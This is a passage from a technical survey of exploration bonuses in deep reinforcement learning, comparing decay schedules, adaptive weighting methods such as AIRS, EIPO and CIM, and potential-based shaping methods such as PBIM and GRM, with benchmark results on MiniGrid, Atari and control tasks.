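Early in training, nearly every state is new and the prediction networks are untrained, so novelty bonuses are close to random. Random rewards might therefore give similar exploration without the extra networks. The noise averages to zero whatever the agent does, so it does not change the expected return of any policy and cannot create a permanent attraction like the screen, even without a schedule. It does make the agent's learning updates more varied, which leads the agent to try more kinds of behaviour. The schedule reduces the noise so that learning is more precise later in training.

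Ma and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated robot tasks, each with a sparse and a dense version of the reward. They added the noise to two standard algorithms, SAC and PPO, and both did better with it on every task. In the sparse version of a task where a robot arm pushes a block to a target, SAC scored 0 without the noise and 75.6 with it, compared with 41.3 for RND. More structured exploration methods often learned in fewer steps. Ma and colleagues also say their method works poorly when rewards are extremely sparse or distant.

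They then varied the point at which the noise reached zero. These are some of the final scores with sparse rewards:

| Task and algorithm | Zero after 10% of training | After 30% | After 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block, PPO | 28.2 | 40.3 | 52.6 |
| Pushing a block, SAC | 69.4 | 75.6 | 72.9 |
| Turning a block in a robot hand, SAC | 73.2 | 68.3 | 67.4 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand, SAC | 49.8 | 44.4 | 43.4 |

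Across both versions of the reward and both algorithms, stopping the noise at 30% of training was best in 17 of 35 comparisons, stopping at 50% in 10 and stopping at 10% in 8. This count leaves out one comparison for which the paper gives two conflicting scores. The 30% setting was also the researchers' default. Most of the differences were modest, and some may be chance, but PPO's score on pushing a block nearly doubled when the noise stopped at 50% instead of 10%. SAC showed no such trend on the same task, so a good schedule for one algorithm may be a poor one for another. These results come from noise that leaves the objective unchanged. A bonus that attracts the agent to particular states could be much more sensitive to how quickly it decays.

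### Schedules found by evolutionary search

Instead of choosing a schedule by hand, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, searched for one automatically. The reward had the form

task reward + 0.003 × [ α(t) × agency + β(t) × novelty + γ(t) × closeness ]

Here γ(t) is a weight, not the discount factor. The agency reward is 1 whenever an action changes the agent's position, its direction or what it carries. Novelty is the count bonus 1/√N, and closeness rises as the agent approaches the goal. Each of the three weights is set at five points in training, with straight lines between them, so a complete schedule has 15 numbers.

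Four evolutionary algorithms each ran for 15 generations, starting from 12 candidate schedules. For each candidate, the program trained a new agent and measured its task reward alone over 50 episodes. All the training in the search used the same random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a run. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then tested the best schedule from each search with ten seeds on two MiniGrid tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a square. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key and fetch a ball from a locked room. The average task returns were:

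| Reward schedule | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Evolved with L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Evolved with DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Evolved with CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Evolved with xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Equal, constant weights | 0 | 0 |
| Agency, then novelty, then closeness | 0 | 0 |
| Closeness, then novelty, then agency | 0 | 0.628 |

The evidence that evolution found better schedules is weak. The largest gain on DoorKey (0.076) is smaller than the standard deviation between runs with the task reward alone (0.135), and the study reports no significance tests. On KeyCorridor, the search found nothing better than the best of its first candidates, and three of the four schedules did worse than no bonus. Two of those schedules failed completely on seven of the ten seeds, although they had been the best candidates on the seed used for the search.

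The harm from the hand-made schedules is much clearer. Five of their six results were zero, on tasks that agents without a bonus learned well. This is probably because the bonuses for agency and closeness do not fade with experience. An agent can collect both by moving around near the goal until time runs out, but reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the bonuses. The hand-made schedules changed which bonus was largest, which does not necessarily reduce the total.

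All eight evolved schedules began with novelty as the largest component, and five also ended that way. Novelty is the only component that shrinks by itself, so a large final weight on it may have little effect in states the agent knows well. The best schedule on each task instead shifted towards closeness, which at least directs the agent towards the goal. None of the searches required the weights to reach zero, and the overall scale stayed fixed at 0.003, so the study does not show whether removing the bonus completely would have been better.

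### Ending too early, too late or never

If the bonus fades before the agent has found the task reward, the agent can settle on a worse policy. Ma and colleagues describe a case in a version of MountainCar that gives a reward of 1 for driving to the top of a hill and subtracts a small penalty for each use of force. Plain SAC, which already has a built-in incentive for random actions, soon learned to apply no force, avoiding every penalty but never reaching the top. The same algorithm with reward noise explored more widely and learned to reach it. Removing an exploration bonus from an agent that has settled on doing nothing would only reinforce that behavior.

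If the bonus fades too late, the agent has little time to practise the task under its true objective, as in the linear schedules above. A schedule that only lowers the bonus also cannot raise it again when the agent reaches a new and harder part of the task. Some games need more exploration late in training, which is a problem for RND with a decaying weight (Decay-RND), discussed in the next section. Changing the reward quickly may also disturb learning, because the value estimates have to follow a changing target. Bahrpeyma describes the relation between the speed of such changes and the stability of learning as unresolved.

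A schedule also assumes that the agent will at some point have explored enough, which may never be true of an agent that keeps learning while in use. If λ goes to zero and the world then changes, the agent has no incentive to look for better options. Keeping λ above some minimum preserves the incentive, but the designer then has to choose that minimum as carefully as any other fixed weight. In the screen example, a minimum above 0.035 would keep the agent in front of the screen permanently.

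Bonuses that shrink by themselves have a related weakness in that they can stay small after the world changes. The count bonus for a state with 10,000 visits is only 0.01, even if everything in the state has changed since the last visit. Information gain has the same problem if the agent's model assumes a fixed world. If the channel frequencies change after 10,000 presses of the television's button, an agent that weighs all its observations equally needs another 10,000 presses to move its estimates halfway to the new frequencies. Prediction error rises again when the world changes, but it also stays high wherever the world is random.

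One remedy is to give old experience less weight. Suppose watching the screen earns a count bonus with λ fixed at 0.1, as in the first section, where the agent watched eight times and then turned to the task. If its count of past looks halves every 1,000 episodes, the bonus slowly grows until the agent looks again. In the long run it looks about once every 190 episodes. Each look lowers that episode's task return by 0.035, so the agent keeps exploring at an average loss of about 0.0002 per episode. The designer still has to choose how quickly the count fades, based on how often the environment changes.

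## Letting task performance set the weight

A decay schedule lowers the bonus as training goes on, whether or not the agent has found the task reward. Several methods instead adjust the bonus according to how well the agent does at the task. An agent that already earns a high task return can manage with a small bonus, while one that is stuck may need a larger one. However, exploration usually lowers task return at first and raises it only once the agent has found something and learned to use it, so a rule that reacts to current results may end exploration too early.

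### Trying several settings and keeping what works

The most direct approach is to adjust λ during training to maximise the task return, as Lee and Chung do in *Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation with Decision Awareness*. On MiniGrid tasks with sparse rewards, they found that common bonus methods depend heavily on the ratio of bonus to task reward. Their method, AIMDA, worked stably on several hard tasks without separate tuning for each.

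Agent57, a game-playing system that DeepMind published in 2020, learns a family of policies, each with its own bonus weight and discount factor. A controller chooses which policy to run in the next episode. It treats this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide pulls between the slot machine that has paid best so far and machines that have hardly been tried. In Agent57, each policy is a machine, and the game score for the episode, without the bonus, serves as the payout. The controller uses only recent episodes, so it can move from exploratory policies to task-focused ones and back. Agent57 was the first system to beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games, but the bandit explains only part of this result because Agent57 also differed from earlier systems in other ways.

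Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Intrinsic Reward Shaping for Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a bandit to choose the type of bonus instead of its weight. One of the options in their method, AIRS, is no bonus at all. Before collecting each batch of training data, AIRS picks the option i with the highest

Q(i) + c √(log t / N(i))

Here Q(i) is the average task return over the last few batches that used option i, as estimated by the agent's value function. N(i) is the number of times AIRS has chosen the option, t is the total number of choices so far, and c determines how readily AIRS retries options it has rarely chosen.

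Suppose the only options in the screen example are the screen bonus and no bonus. The agent earns a task return of 0 with the bonus and 0.349 without it, and c is 0.1, as in AIRS's MiniGrid tests. After trying the bonus once, AIRS would not choose it again until about the 200,000th batch. But if the agent has never completed the task, both averages are zero, so AIRS chooses whichever option it has used less, and the bonus is on about half the time.

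This calculation assumes that the agent's behaviour changes as soon as the bonus does. But every option trains the same policy, so Q(i) partly reflects what the agent learned under the other options. For example, a bonus may lead the agent to a new source of reward just before AIRS switches the bonus off, and the higher returns that follow are then credited to the no-bonus option.

The main test was Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. AIRS could choose one of three bonuses or none. Yuan and colleagues picked bonuses that do not vanish with repeated visits, which makes the bandit's choices matter more. Adding any one of these bonuses permanently made the underlying learning algorithm worse, but a run with AIRS had a 67% chance of beating a run of that algorithm without a bonus. AIRS chose no bonus for 33.7% of training on one game, BigFish, and for 66.5% on another,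 Ninja. On two games it used the same bonus throughout. AIRS learned more slowly at first, when the value function's estimates of task return were still poor.

AIRS still requires choosing λ. In its three MiniGrid tasks, the best starting weight ranged from 0.005 to 0.1, and the researchers searched for it by hand.

### Correlation and information as signals

Agent57 and AIRS apply one setting everywhere at a time, even though an agent may know one room thoroughly and another hardly at all. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to give each state its own weight w(s). Their agent receives

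r + 0.001 × w(s) × b

where b is the ICM bonus for prediction error and w(s) lies between 0.1 and 2. The network learns to increase the correlation, within each batch of experience, between the weighted bonus w(s) × b and the discounted task reward that came afterwards. The bonus therefore grows in states from which the agent goes on to earn task reward, and shrinks elsewhere. A penalty pulls w(s) towards 1 when the correlation gives no clear direction.

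On four of five MiniGrid tasks, this method, ACWI, matched or outperformed agents with fixed weights. On two tasks where the agent has to open doors, the learned weights spread out as the agent improved, then fell almost to their minimum by the end of training. With fixed weights, the bonuses stayed roughly constant. A likely reason is that Nguyen and Nguyen standardise b within each batch, so above-average errors produce a bonus however small all the errors become.

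The fixed weights in the comparison ranged from 0.1 to 2, but it is unclear from the paper whether the researchers also multiplied these by 0.001. If they did not, ACWI's bonus had at most a fiftieth of the weight of any fixed-weight bonus, and this smaller scale might account for much of its advantage.

Correlation with later reward is also an imperfect sign that exploration is useful. States near the goal come before high returns whether or not exploring there helps, so ACWI could raise the bonus where the agent should just finish the task. The limits on w(s) reduce this risk by capping the full weight on the bonus at 0.002, below the threshold of about 0.009 in the screen example at ACWI's discount factor of 0.99. But this protection comes from the upper limit and the scale of 0.001, which the designers fixed in advance.

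In *MAXINFORL*, Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024) train an agent to maximise its estimated return plus two bonuses, one for choosing actions at random and one for information gain. They tune the weight on information gain by comparing the current policy with a copy of it that updates more slowly, rather than by comparing task returns. The weight rises when the current policy is likely to gain less information than the copy, and falls when it is likely to gain more.

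This rule ties exploration to its recent level. An agent that had settled in front of the random screen would explore about as much as its older copy, so the weight would not change. The agent could still leave, because a familiar screen soon stops providing information. The choice of bonus therefore keeps it subordinate to the task, rather than the tuning of its weight. Sukhija and colleagues also prove that their learning rule converges to the best policy for the return with both bonuses included, which need not be the best policy for the task. In their experiments on simulated control tasks, MaxInfoRL performed at least as well as SAC alone and four other ways of adding a bonus to SAC.

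### The task as a constraint

MaxInfoRL in effect maximises return subject to a minimum amount of exploration. Uchibe and Doya's *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards* had reversed these roles by 2007. Its algorithm seeks the highest long-term average intrinsic reward among policies whose extrinsic rewards meet set limits. A policy that earns too little at the task is unacceptable, however large its intrinsic reward. Limits of the same form can also restrict harm, as a later section describes.

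In the screen example, requiring a task return of 0.30 has nearly the same effect as the limit on lost return in the first section. The agent can look at the screen once before it does the task, but not twice. This holds however large the bonus is, but the designer has to know what return to require. If the task took 15 steps, the best possible return would be 0.206 and no policy could meet the requirement.

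Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), the method of Chen and colleagues, avoids a hand-picked number by requiring the highest task return that any policy can earn:

maximise J_mix(π) subject to J_task(π) = max J_task

The policy may still collect bonuses, but only where they cost nothing at the task. A multiplier α turns this into a problem that a learning algorithm can work on:

min over α ≥ 0 of max over π of [ J_mix(π) + α( J_task(π) − max J_task ) ]

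The maximisation trains the policy for a given α, and the minimisation raises α while the policy falls short. The last term does not depend on π, so for a given α the policy simply maximises the discounted sum of

(1 + α)r + λb

A larger α makes the task reward count for more. In the screen example with λ = 1, doing the task is worth (1 + α) × 0.349 and watching the screen is worth 10, so α must exceed about 27.7 before the agent does the task. At that value, the bonus has a relative weight of 1/28.7, or 0.035, the same threshold as before.

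Because max J_task is unknown, EIPO trains two policies. The mixed policy, π_mix, learns from the task reward and the bonus together. The task policy, π_task, provides an estimate of the best the agent could do at the task alone. EIPO compares the two policies' task returns and alternates between two stages.

In the first stage, the agent acts according to π_task, and EIPO uses the resulting data to improve π_mix under the current α. In the second, the agent acts according to π_mix, and EIPO uses that data to improve π_task. The second stage lets π_task benefit from exploration, since it can learn to collect rewards that π_mix finds while pursuing the bonus. Each stage lasts until its objective stops improving. Chen and colleagues tried switching at every iteration but got worse results, perhaps because neither policy had enough time to learn.

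After each first stage, EIPO updates the multiplier:

α ← α − η( J_task(π_mix) − J_task(π_task) )

where η is a small step size. If the mixed policy earns less task return than the task policy, the bonus is getting in the way and α rises. If the mixed policy earns more, α falls and the bonus gains influence. This second case could never arise if π_task were truly the best policy for the task. EIPO can therefore increase exploration only because its estimate of the best return is too low.

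To save data, EIPO estimates the gap between the two returns from steps that π_task took. It reweights each step by how much more or less likely π_mix was to take the same action, which is reliable only while the policies are similar. If π_task did the task perfectly and never looked at the screen, its data would contain no step that shows how much task reward is lost by looking. The estimated gap would then be zero even if π_mix watched the screen forever. Some randomness in π_task helps prevent this.

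The multiplier can also adjust slowly. Chen and colleagues start α at 0.5 and use a step size of 0.005. A constant gap of 0.349 would then raise α by 0.0017 per update, so α would take about 15,600 updates to reach 27.7. Most of their training runs had 3,000 iterations. They rescale the rewards in their experiments, so the bonus need not outweigh the task reward by so much at the start, but the initial balance still matters.

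Other methods with more than one policy, such as the one in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026), keep the bonus out of the main policy's objective altogether. A later section covers this approach.

### EIPO on a small map and on Atari

Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO on a small map like the one in the first section. They placed dots at random in the bottom corridor in every episode so that RND's bonus there would not fade. Over five runs, the RND agent did worse than an agent with no bonus. EIPO did slightly better, possibly because the agent with no bonus sometimes never found the goal.

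α fell during the first half-million steps on this map, which gave the bonus more influence. It levelled off as the agent began to find the goal, then rose after about a million steps. The update rule is meant to produce this later rise. The early fall is harder to explain, since two policies that never reach the goal have the same task return. It must have come from occasional successes or from errors in the estimated gap.

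The larger test covered 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. All the agents used the learning algorithm PPO. Chen and colleagues tested PPO with the task reward alone, plain RND, and RND with normalised task rewards. They used the same normalisation in the remaining methods. Decay-RND lowers the intrinsic reward's weight linearly. Decoupled-RND trains two policies and penalises differences between them, but does not compare their task returns. They also tested noisy networks, which explore by adding random noise to the policy's parameters.

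The main measure was the probability that a run of one method beat a run of another on the same game. RND's probability of beating task-only training was 0.49, so on this measure the bonus made no overall difference. EIPO's was 0.65 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.67). EIPO also beat every other method more often than not, and its probability of beating Decay-RND was 0.59. Decoupled-RND did no better against task-only training than RND with normalised rewards. Keeping two similar policies therefore doesn't fully explain EIPO's advantage, which suggests that the constraint matters.

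This measure counts wins without regard to their size. The average scores on individual games were more varied:

| Game | Task reward only | RND | RND, normalised task reward | Decay-RND | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
| Carnival | 5,019 | 5,053 | 4,513 | 4,791 | 5,534 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
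| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,452 | 1,146 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |

On James Bond, RND scored less than a third of what PPO scored without a bonus. EIPO avoided this loss, but so did RND with normalised task rewards, so most of the recovery came from the normalisation. Star Gunner is a clearer success for EIPO. On Gopher, EIPO scored slightly below task-only training, while RND and Decay-RND both made large gains. EIPO averaged less than task-only training on about a dozen games, mostly by modest margins.

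The game Carnival shows why a decay schedule can fail. In most games α rose during training, reducing the bonus's influence as a decay schedule would, but in some it fell. On Carnival, EIPO's score jumped near the end of training as α fell and the bonus regained influence. Decay-RND had by then reduced the bonus and could not increase it again. Chen and colleagues used the same decay schedule for every game, so a schedule designed for each game might still do as well as EIPO.

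They also checked whether tuning a fixed weight for each game would do as well as EIPO. On six games, they tried five values of the weight λ, which made the bonus anywhere from much smaller to much larger than the task reward. The value that made the two about equal was 5 on Venture and 388 on Enduro. Making them equal greatly helped RND on James Bond but hurt it on Yars' Revenge, and no setting worked well on all six games. EIPO outperformed RND even when RND used a weight chosen for each game. This supports changing the balance during training, though trying five values per game is a coarse search.

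Chen and colleagues looked separately at the 30 games on which RND had beaten task-only training, because success on easy games could hide failure on hard ones. They subtracted the random-play score from each method's score and from the task-only score, then divided the first result by the second. EIPO averaged 436 on this scale and RND with normalised task rewards 427, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

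Montezuma's Revenge accounts for nearly all of these averages. Task-only training scored about 0.2 points there, so EIPO's 2,485 points count as a score of roughly 12,000, which adds about 400 to an average over 30 games. The medians are more informative, at 1.22 for RND, 1.13 for EIPO and 1.05 for RND with normalised task rewards. EIPO thus kept much of the bonus's benefit on these games, but there is little sign that it explored better than RND. The set also represents hard exploration only loosely, since it includes games such as Breakout and Boxing, where PPO does well without any bonus.

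Finally, Chen and colleagues tested six games with ICM in place of RND, keeping the same initial α and step size. The gains were less consistent. In Kaboom!, the screen flashes bright colours when the player dies, which ICM predicts poorly, so the agent earns a large bonus for dying. EIPO reduced the resulting loss in performance. In Enduro, EIPO could not reduce the bonus enough, and the agent did worse than one without a bonus. The bonus's relative weight is λ/(1 + α), which approaches zero as α grows but never reaches it.

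### A floor that rises with the score

EIPO asks for the best possible task return from the start. Zheng, Ma and Wang (2022), in *CIM*, use a less demanding constraint, closer to that of Uchibe and Doya. Their method, Constrained Intrinsic Motivation (CIM), maximises the bonus subject to a floor F on the task return. After each round of training, CIM sets the next floor slightly above what the agent has just earned:

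F = g × (task return in the previous round), with g > 1

It then adjusts a multiplier μ,

μ ← μ − η( J_task − F )

and trains the agent on the task reward plus the bonus divided by μ, or by 1 if μ is smaller than that. Before the agent has earned anything, both the return and the floor are zero, so μ does not change and the bonus has its full weight. Once the agent starts to succeed, the floor stays ahead of it and the bonus shrinks.

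At the end of training, the agent can no longer improve, but the floor is still higher than its return. In the screen example, if g is 1.1 and the agent always does the task, the floor is 0.384, which no policy can reach. The multiplier therefore keeps rising, and the bonus's weight tends to zero. CIM thus acts like a decay schedule that starts at the first success and runs faster when the agent earns more.

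CIM's floor can also fall. If the agent does the task in one round and goes back to the screen in the next, its return drops below the floor and μ rises once. In the following round the floor is zero, so the constraint no longer discourages watching the screen. EIPO is better protected against this because π_task can retain what it learned about the task. Basing CIM's floor on the best return so far would remove this weakness, but one lucky round could then set the floor too high.

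Zheng and colleagues tested CIM on five control tasks with sparse rewards. PPO failed on all five without a bonus. In one task, the agent had to find a target with a radius of 10 centimetres on a map of four rooms measuring 12 by 12 metres. CIM reached it in about 80% of attempts. The other tasks were swinging up a pendulum and making simulated bodies run 20 metres, walk 10 metres or stand up. CIM did better than the four other bonus methods on every task. It did worse without the multiplier, and adding the multiplier to other bonuses often improved them. In the running task, the multiplier raised one method's performance by nearly half.

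CIM's results came partly from the multiplier and partly from the researchers telling the agent which parts of the state mattered. For the humanoid that had to stand up, the bonus depended only on the torso's height and vertical speed, out of 376 numbers that describe the body. Such a bonus already steers exploration roughly toward the task, so the multiplier has less distraction to correct. Adding the multiplier did not help when the bonus failed to lead the agent to the reward, as with ICM in the walking task.

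### An unknown best and an empty constraint

EIPO's constraint depends on an accurate estimate of the best task return. If π_task and π_mix have converged on the same mediocre strategy, the gap between their returns is zero and α does not change. Both policies then meet the constraint in practice, even though their returns are far below the best task return, which the constraint formally requires.

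The estimate can also make EIPO suppress useful exploration. Sukhija and colleagues tested this in three simulated control tasks with an added penalty for forceful actions. SAC without a bonus often learned to do nothing, as in the previous section's hill-climbing task. EIPO combined with SAC quickly reduced the bonus weight to zero and also did poorly.

The update rule suggests why. Suppose doing nothing earns 0, exploring earns -0.1 because of penalties, and solving the task would earn 1. Until the agent has solved the task, its best known strategy is to do nothing. A mixed policy that explores earns 0.1 less, so the bonus appears to harm task performance. This raises α and reduces exploration, even though the bonus is the agent's best chance of solving the task.

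In the same tests, two agents that pursued only a bonus for a period set by hand, then switched to the task reward, did better than EIPO. A schedule that ignores the task return can therefore help when early returns are misleading. The result comes from one adaptation of EIPO to a different learning algorithm, and that adaptation's settings may explain some of the failure.

A different problem arises when the agent has not yet received any task reward, positive or negative. The true gap in EIPO is then zero, CIM's floor is zero, AIRS has no basis for choosing between options, and ACWI has no correlation to learn from. Nguyen and Nguyen saw this in their fifth task, in which the agent must cross a large empty room to reach the goal. Most attempts ended without any task reward, the learned weights stayed near their starting value, and ACWI had no clear advantage over a fixed weight.

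This may be harmless if the bonus eventually leads the agent to the reward, as it often does with a count bonus or in a maze. But the agent gets stuck if the bonus comes from something like the random screen. With CIM, an agent that always watches the screen has a task return of zero in every round, so it never violates its constraint. With EIPO, π_task might still find the reward while acting on its own, but random play rarely completes the task.

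A floor that the designer sets in advance, as in the first section, avoids the empty constraint, because an agent that only watches the screen falls below the floor from the first episode. But multiplying a reward that the agent has never received does not help the agent find it. The rising multiplier only weakens the bonus relative to the task reward, including any part of the bonus that was leading the agent towards the goal.

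## Reshaping the bonus so that the best policy stays the same

A multiplier limits the damage from a bonus by giving the task reward more weight. Another approach changes the bonus itself so that its total is the same whichever route the agent takes. The agent still gains from reaching a new place, but later deductions cancel the gain. The bonus can then speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

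### Potentials and the telescoping sum

The idea comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for progress towards a goal. Such rewards often backfire. Forbes and colleagues cite a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in small circles because it was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalised for moving away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules this out. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number, and adds a reward for each move from a state s to a next state s′:

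F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a reward, and moving back down costs one. Along any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted sum of these rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

The intermediate terms cancel, so after n steps the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The same argument works from any later state s, where shaping lowers the value of every action by Φ(s) and so does not change which action is best.

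In the screen example, suppose the screen has a potential of 1 and the starting state a potential of 0. Turning to the screen earns 0.9. Each further step of watching loses 0.1 (0.9 − 1), and the discounted sum of these losses is 0.9, which cancels the initial gain. Watching forever therefore adds nothing, however large the potential is.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any shaping reward of another form changes the best policy in some task, so a designer who knows nothing about the task has to use a potential. Other forms can also work if the designer knows the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) describes the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a particular task.

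### Episode endings and training history

The proof needs the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) to vanish, which happens only if the process goes on forever or always ends in the same way. Most training runs consist of episodes that stop after N steps, so γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the sum. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, moving to the first is worth 1,000γ and moving to the second is worth 100 + 10γ. With γ at 0.9, these values are 900 and 109, so the agent prefers the first state even though it earns no task reward.

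Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when it runs out of time. The two moves are then worth 0 and 100 again. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in other episodes. Cancelling only the final shaping reward, as Grześ had proposed earlier, does not work because the potentials of the states just before the end can differ in the same way.

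Exploration bonuses create a second difficulty because the 1999 theorem concerns a fixed reward for each move between states, while count-based and RND bonuses also depend on what the agent saw earlier in training.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, extend the proof to potentials that depend on anything at all, including the whole of training. The cancellation still works, since each potential still appears once with each sign. From step t onwards, it leaves

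γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ

and the best policy stays the same if the action at step t has no effect on the expected value of this remainder. Earlier work had met the condition by restricting Φₜ and setting Φ_N to zero. Forbes and colleagues instead allow both terms to depend on the agent's actions, as long as the two effects cancel.

### Paying the bonus back at the end

Their method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), needs no hand-designed potential. If U_t is the discounted sum of bonuses from step t to the end of the episode, then the bonus at step t equals U_t − γU_{t+1}, so every bonus is already a difference of potentials, with Φ_t = −U_t. The designer does not need to know U_t in advance, because the agent receives only the difference. The designer still has to choose the final potential so that the term left over when the differences are summed does not change which policy is best.

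In practice the agent receives its ordinary bonus at every step except the last. If the steps run from 0 to N − 1, the bonus at the last step is replaced by a deduction of

λ( b₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + b₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + b_{N−2}/γ )

The divisions increase the final deduction to make up for discounting, since a deduction at the end counts for less than an equal bonus at the start. Over the whole episode, the bonuses and the deduction then add zero to the return. From step t onwards, the bonuses still to come cancel with their share of the deduction. This leaves only the deduction for bonuses the agent has already received, which the agent can no longer influence.

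The last step of that argument assumes that a bonus does not depend on actions the agent takes after receiving it. Forbes and colleagues call such a bonus future-agnostic. If an action at step ten could change the bonus for step three, it would also change the deduction still to come, and the agent would have a reason to choose or avoid that action. Counts, RND and ICM satisfy the assumption. According to Forbes and colleagues, most empowerment bonuses do not, because the bonus for a state depends partly on the actions that follow. This seems to apply mainly to versions that estimate empowerment from what the agent does next. The exact quantity defined in the first section is a maximum over all the actions available, so the agent's later choices would not change it.

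PBIM's bonus adds up to zero, but it still encourages exploration because learning takes time. It would not help an agent that could already predict all its rewards. A learning agent receives the bonus immediately and is drawn towards new states, but needs much longer to connect those states with the deduction at the end of the episode. If it learns about the deduction before it has found the task reward, the bonus stops encouraging exploration too early.

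### The size of the deduction

Suppose an episode in the screen example lasts 50 steps and the agent watches throughout. It receives 49 bonuses of λ, and the deduction at the last step is

λ( 1/0.9⁴⁹ + 1/0.9⁴⁸ + … + 1/0.9 ) = 10λ( 1/0.9⁴⁹ − 1 ) ≈ 1,736λ

Discounted to the start of the episode, this deduction is worth 9.94λ, exactly as much as the 49 bonuses. But the agent has to learn from the undiscounted number. With λ at 0.1, it gets 0.1 at each of the 49 steps and then loses about 174, when the reward for the task is only 1. A 1% error in predicting the deduction is 17 times the bonus for a look at the screen. The deduction also varies widely between episodes, because it multiplies a bonus from the first step by 175 and one from the second-to-last step by only 1.1. If the episode lasted 100 steps, the deduction would be about 339,000λ.

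Even when the numbers are manageable, the deduction at the final step is nearly always a large penalty, because exploration bonuses are nearly always positive. The agent may learn to avoid states that come late in an episode, which are often the ones it most needs to explore. A normalised version of PBIM subtracts the running average of recent bonuses from each bonus, so that both the bonuses and the deduction average about zero. In the screen example, a perfect average would cancel them both, but an average that was off by a tenth of the bonus would still leave a deduction of 174λ.

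### Paying it back after a delay

Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), also by Forbes and colleagues, lets the designer choose when to take each bonus back. A matching function m(t, i) gives the share of the bonus from step i that is due at step t, and the agent receives

λbₜ − λ Σ m(t, i) bᵢ / γᵗ⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs over all steps i up to t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and no share can fall due before the agent has received the bonus. Taking every bonus back immediately leaves no bonus at all, and taking them all back at the last step gives PBIM. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM covers every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies.

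They concentrate on making the deduction for each bonus after a fixed delay of D steps, with any remaining deductions made at the end of the episode. In the 50-step screen example, a delay of ten steps means that the agent loses 2.87λ ten steps after each bonus, and the final deduction falls from 1,736λ to about 18.7λ. With a delay of one step, the agent in effect receives the difference between the novelty of its current state and that of the previous one. It gains reward by moving into a newer area but loses slightly by staying there, because each deduction is a little larger than the bonus it cancels.

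Forbes and colleagues compared these versions on an 8 × 8 DoorKey map, with a bonus that shrinks as the agent returns to a state but starts again in every episode. The bonus therefore never fades over training, and an agent can profit by putting off the goal. These are the results at a discount factor of 0.995 and the largest weight tested for it:

| Bonus | Steps to reach the goal | Training steps before convergence |
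|---|---|---|
| None | 634.8 (the limit was 640) | Did not converge |
| Plain | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| PBIM | 634.7 | Did not converge |
| PBIM, normalised | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| GRM, ten-step delay, normalised | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
| GRM, one-step delay, normalised | 37.5 | 1.67 million |

The plain bonus made the task learnable, but the agent still took more than 20 unnecessary steps. GRM removed nearly all of these, and normalised PBIM removed less than half. In theory both methods have the same best policy, so the agent trained with normalised PBIM had evidently not reached it. The paper reports the spread across 16 parallel copies of the game, which is little guide to how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

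A second test used a small grid with a cliff, where an agent easily finds the best route without a bonus, so the RND bonus could only hinder it. Agents without a bonus learned the task in about 500 episodes, while agents with plain RND needed about 4,000 to reach similar returns. In all ten runs, agents using either version of GRM with a one-step delay ended on the best route of 13 moves, but agents using the other shaped bonuses did not always do so.

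PBIM's deduction was tolerable on the cliff map because the episodes were short and the discount factor was 0.99. The earliest bonus grows by a factor of only 1.6 over 50 steps. With the same discount factor, it would grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁹ over the 4,500 steps of a long episode of Montezuma's Revenge.

### Changing the bonus only where it matters

Potentials also exclude some bonuses that would leave the best policy unchanged. For example, a bonus that copied the task reward would double the return of every policy, so the best one would stay the same. No potential can reproduce this bonus, because its total depends on what the agent does. GRM would convert it into a reward with a fixed total and lose most of the information in it.

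Forbes and colleagues therefore designed Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) in 2025. It lets the total bonus vary with the agent's actions and steps in only where the bonus would reverse a judgement about the task. Two quantities decide this. The first compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour in the same state, counting only the task reward:

A_task = Q_task(s, a) − V_task(s)

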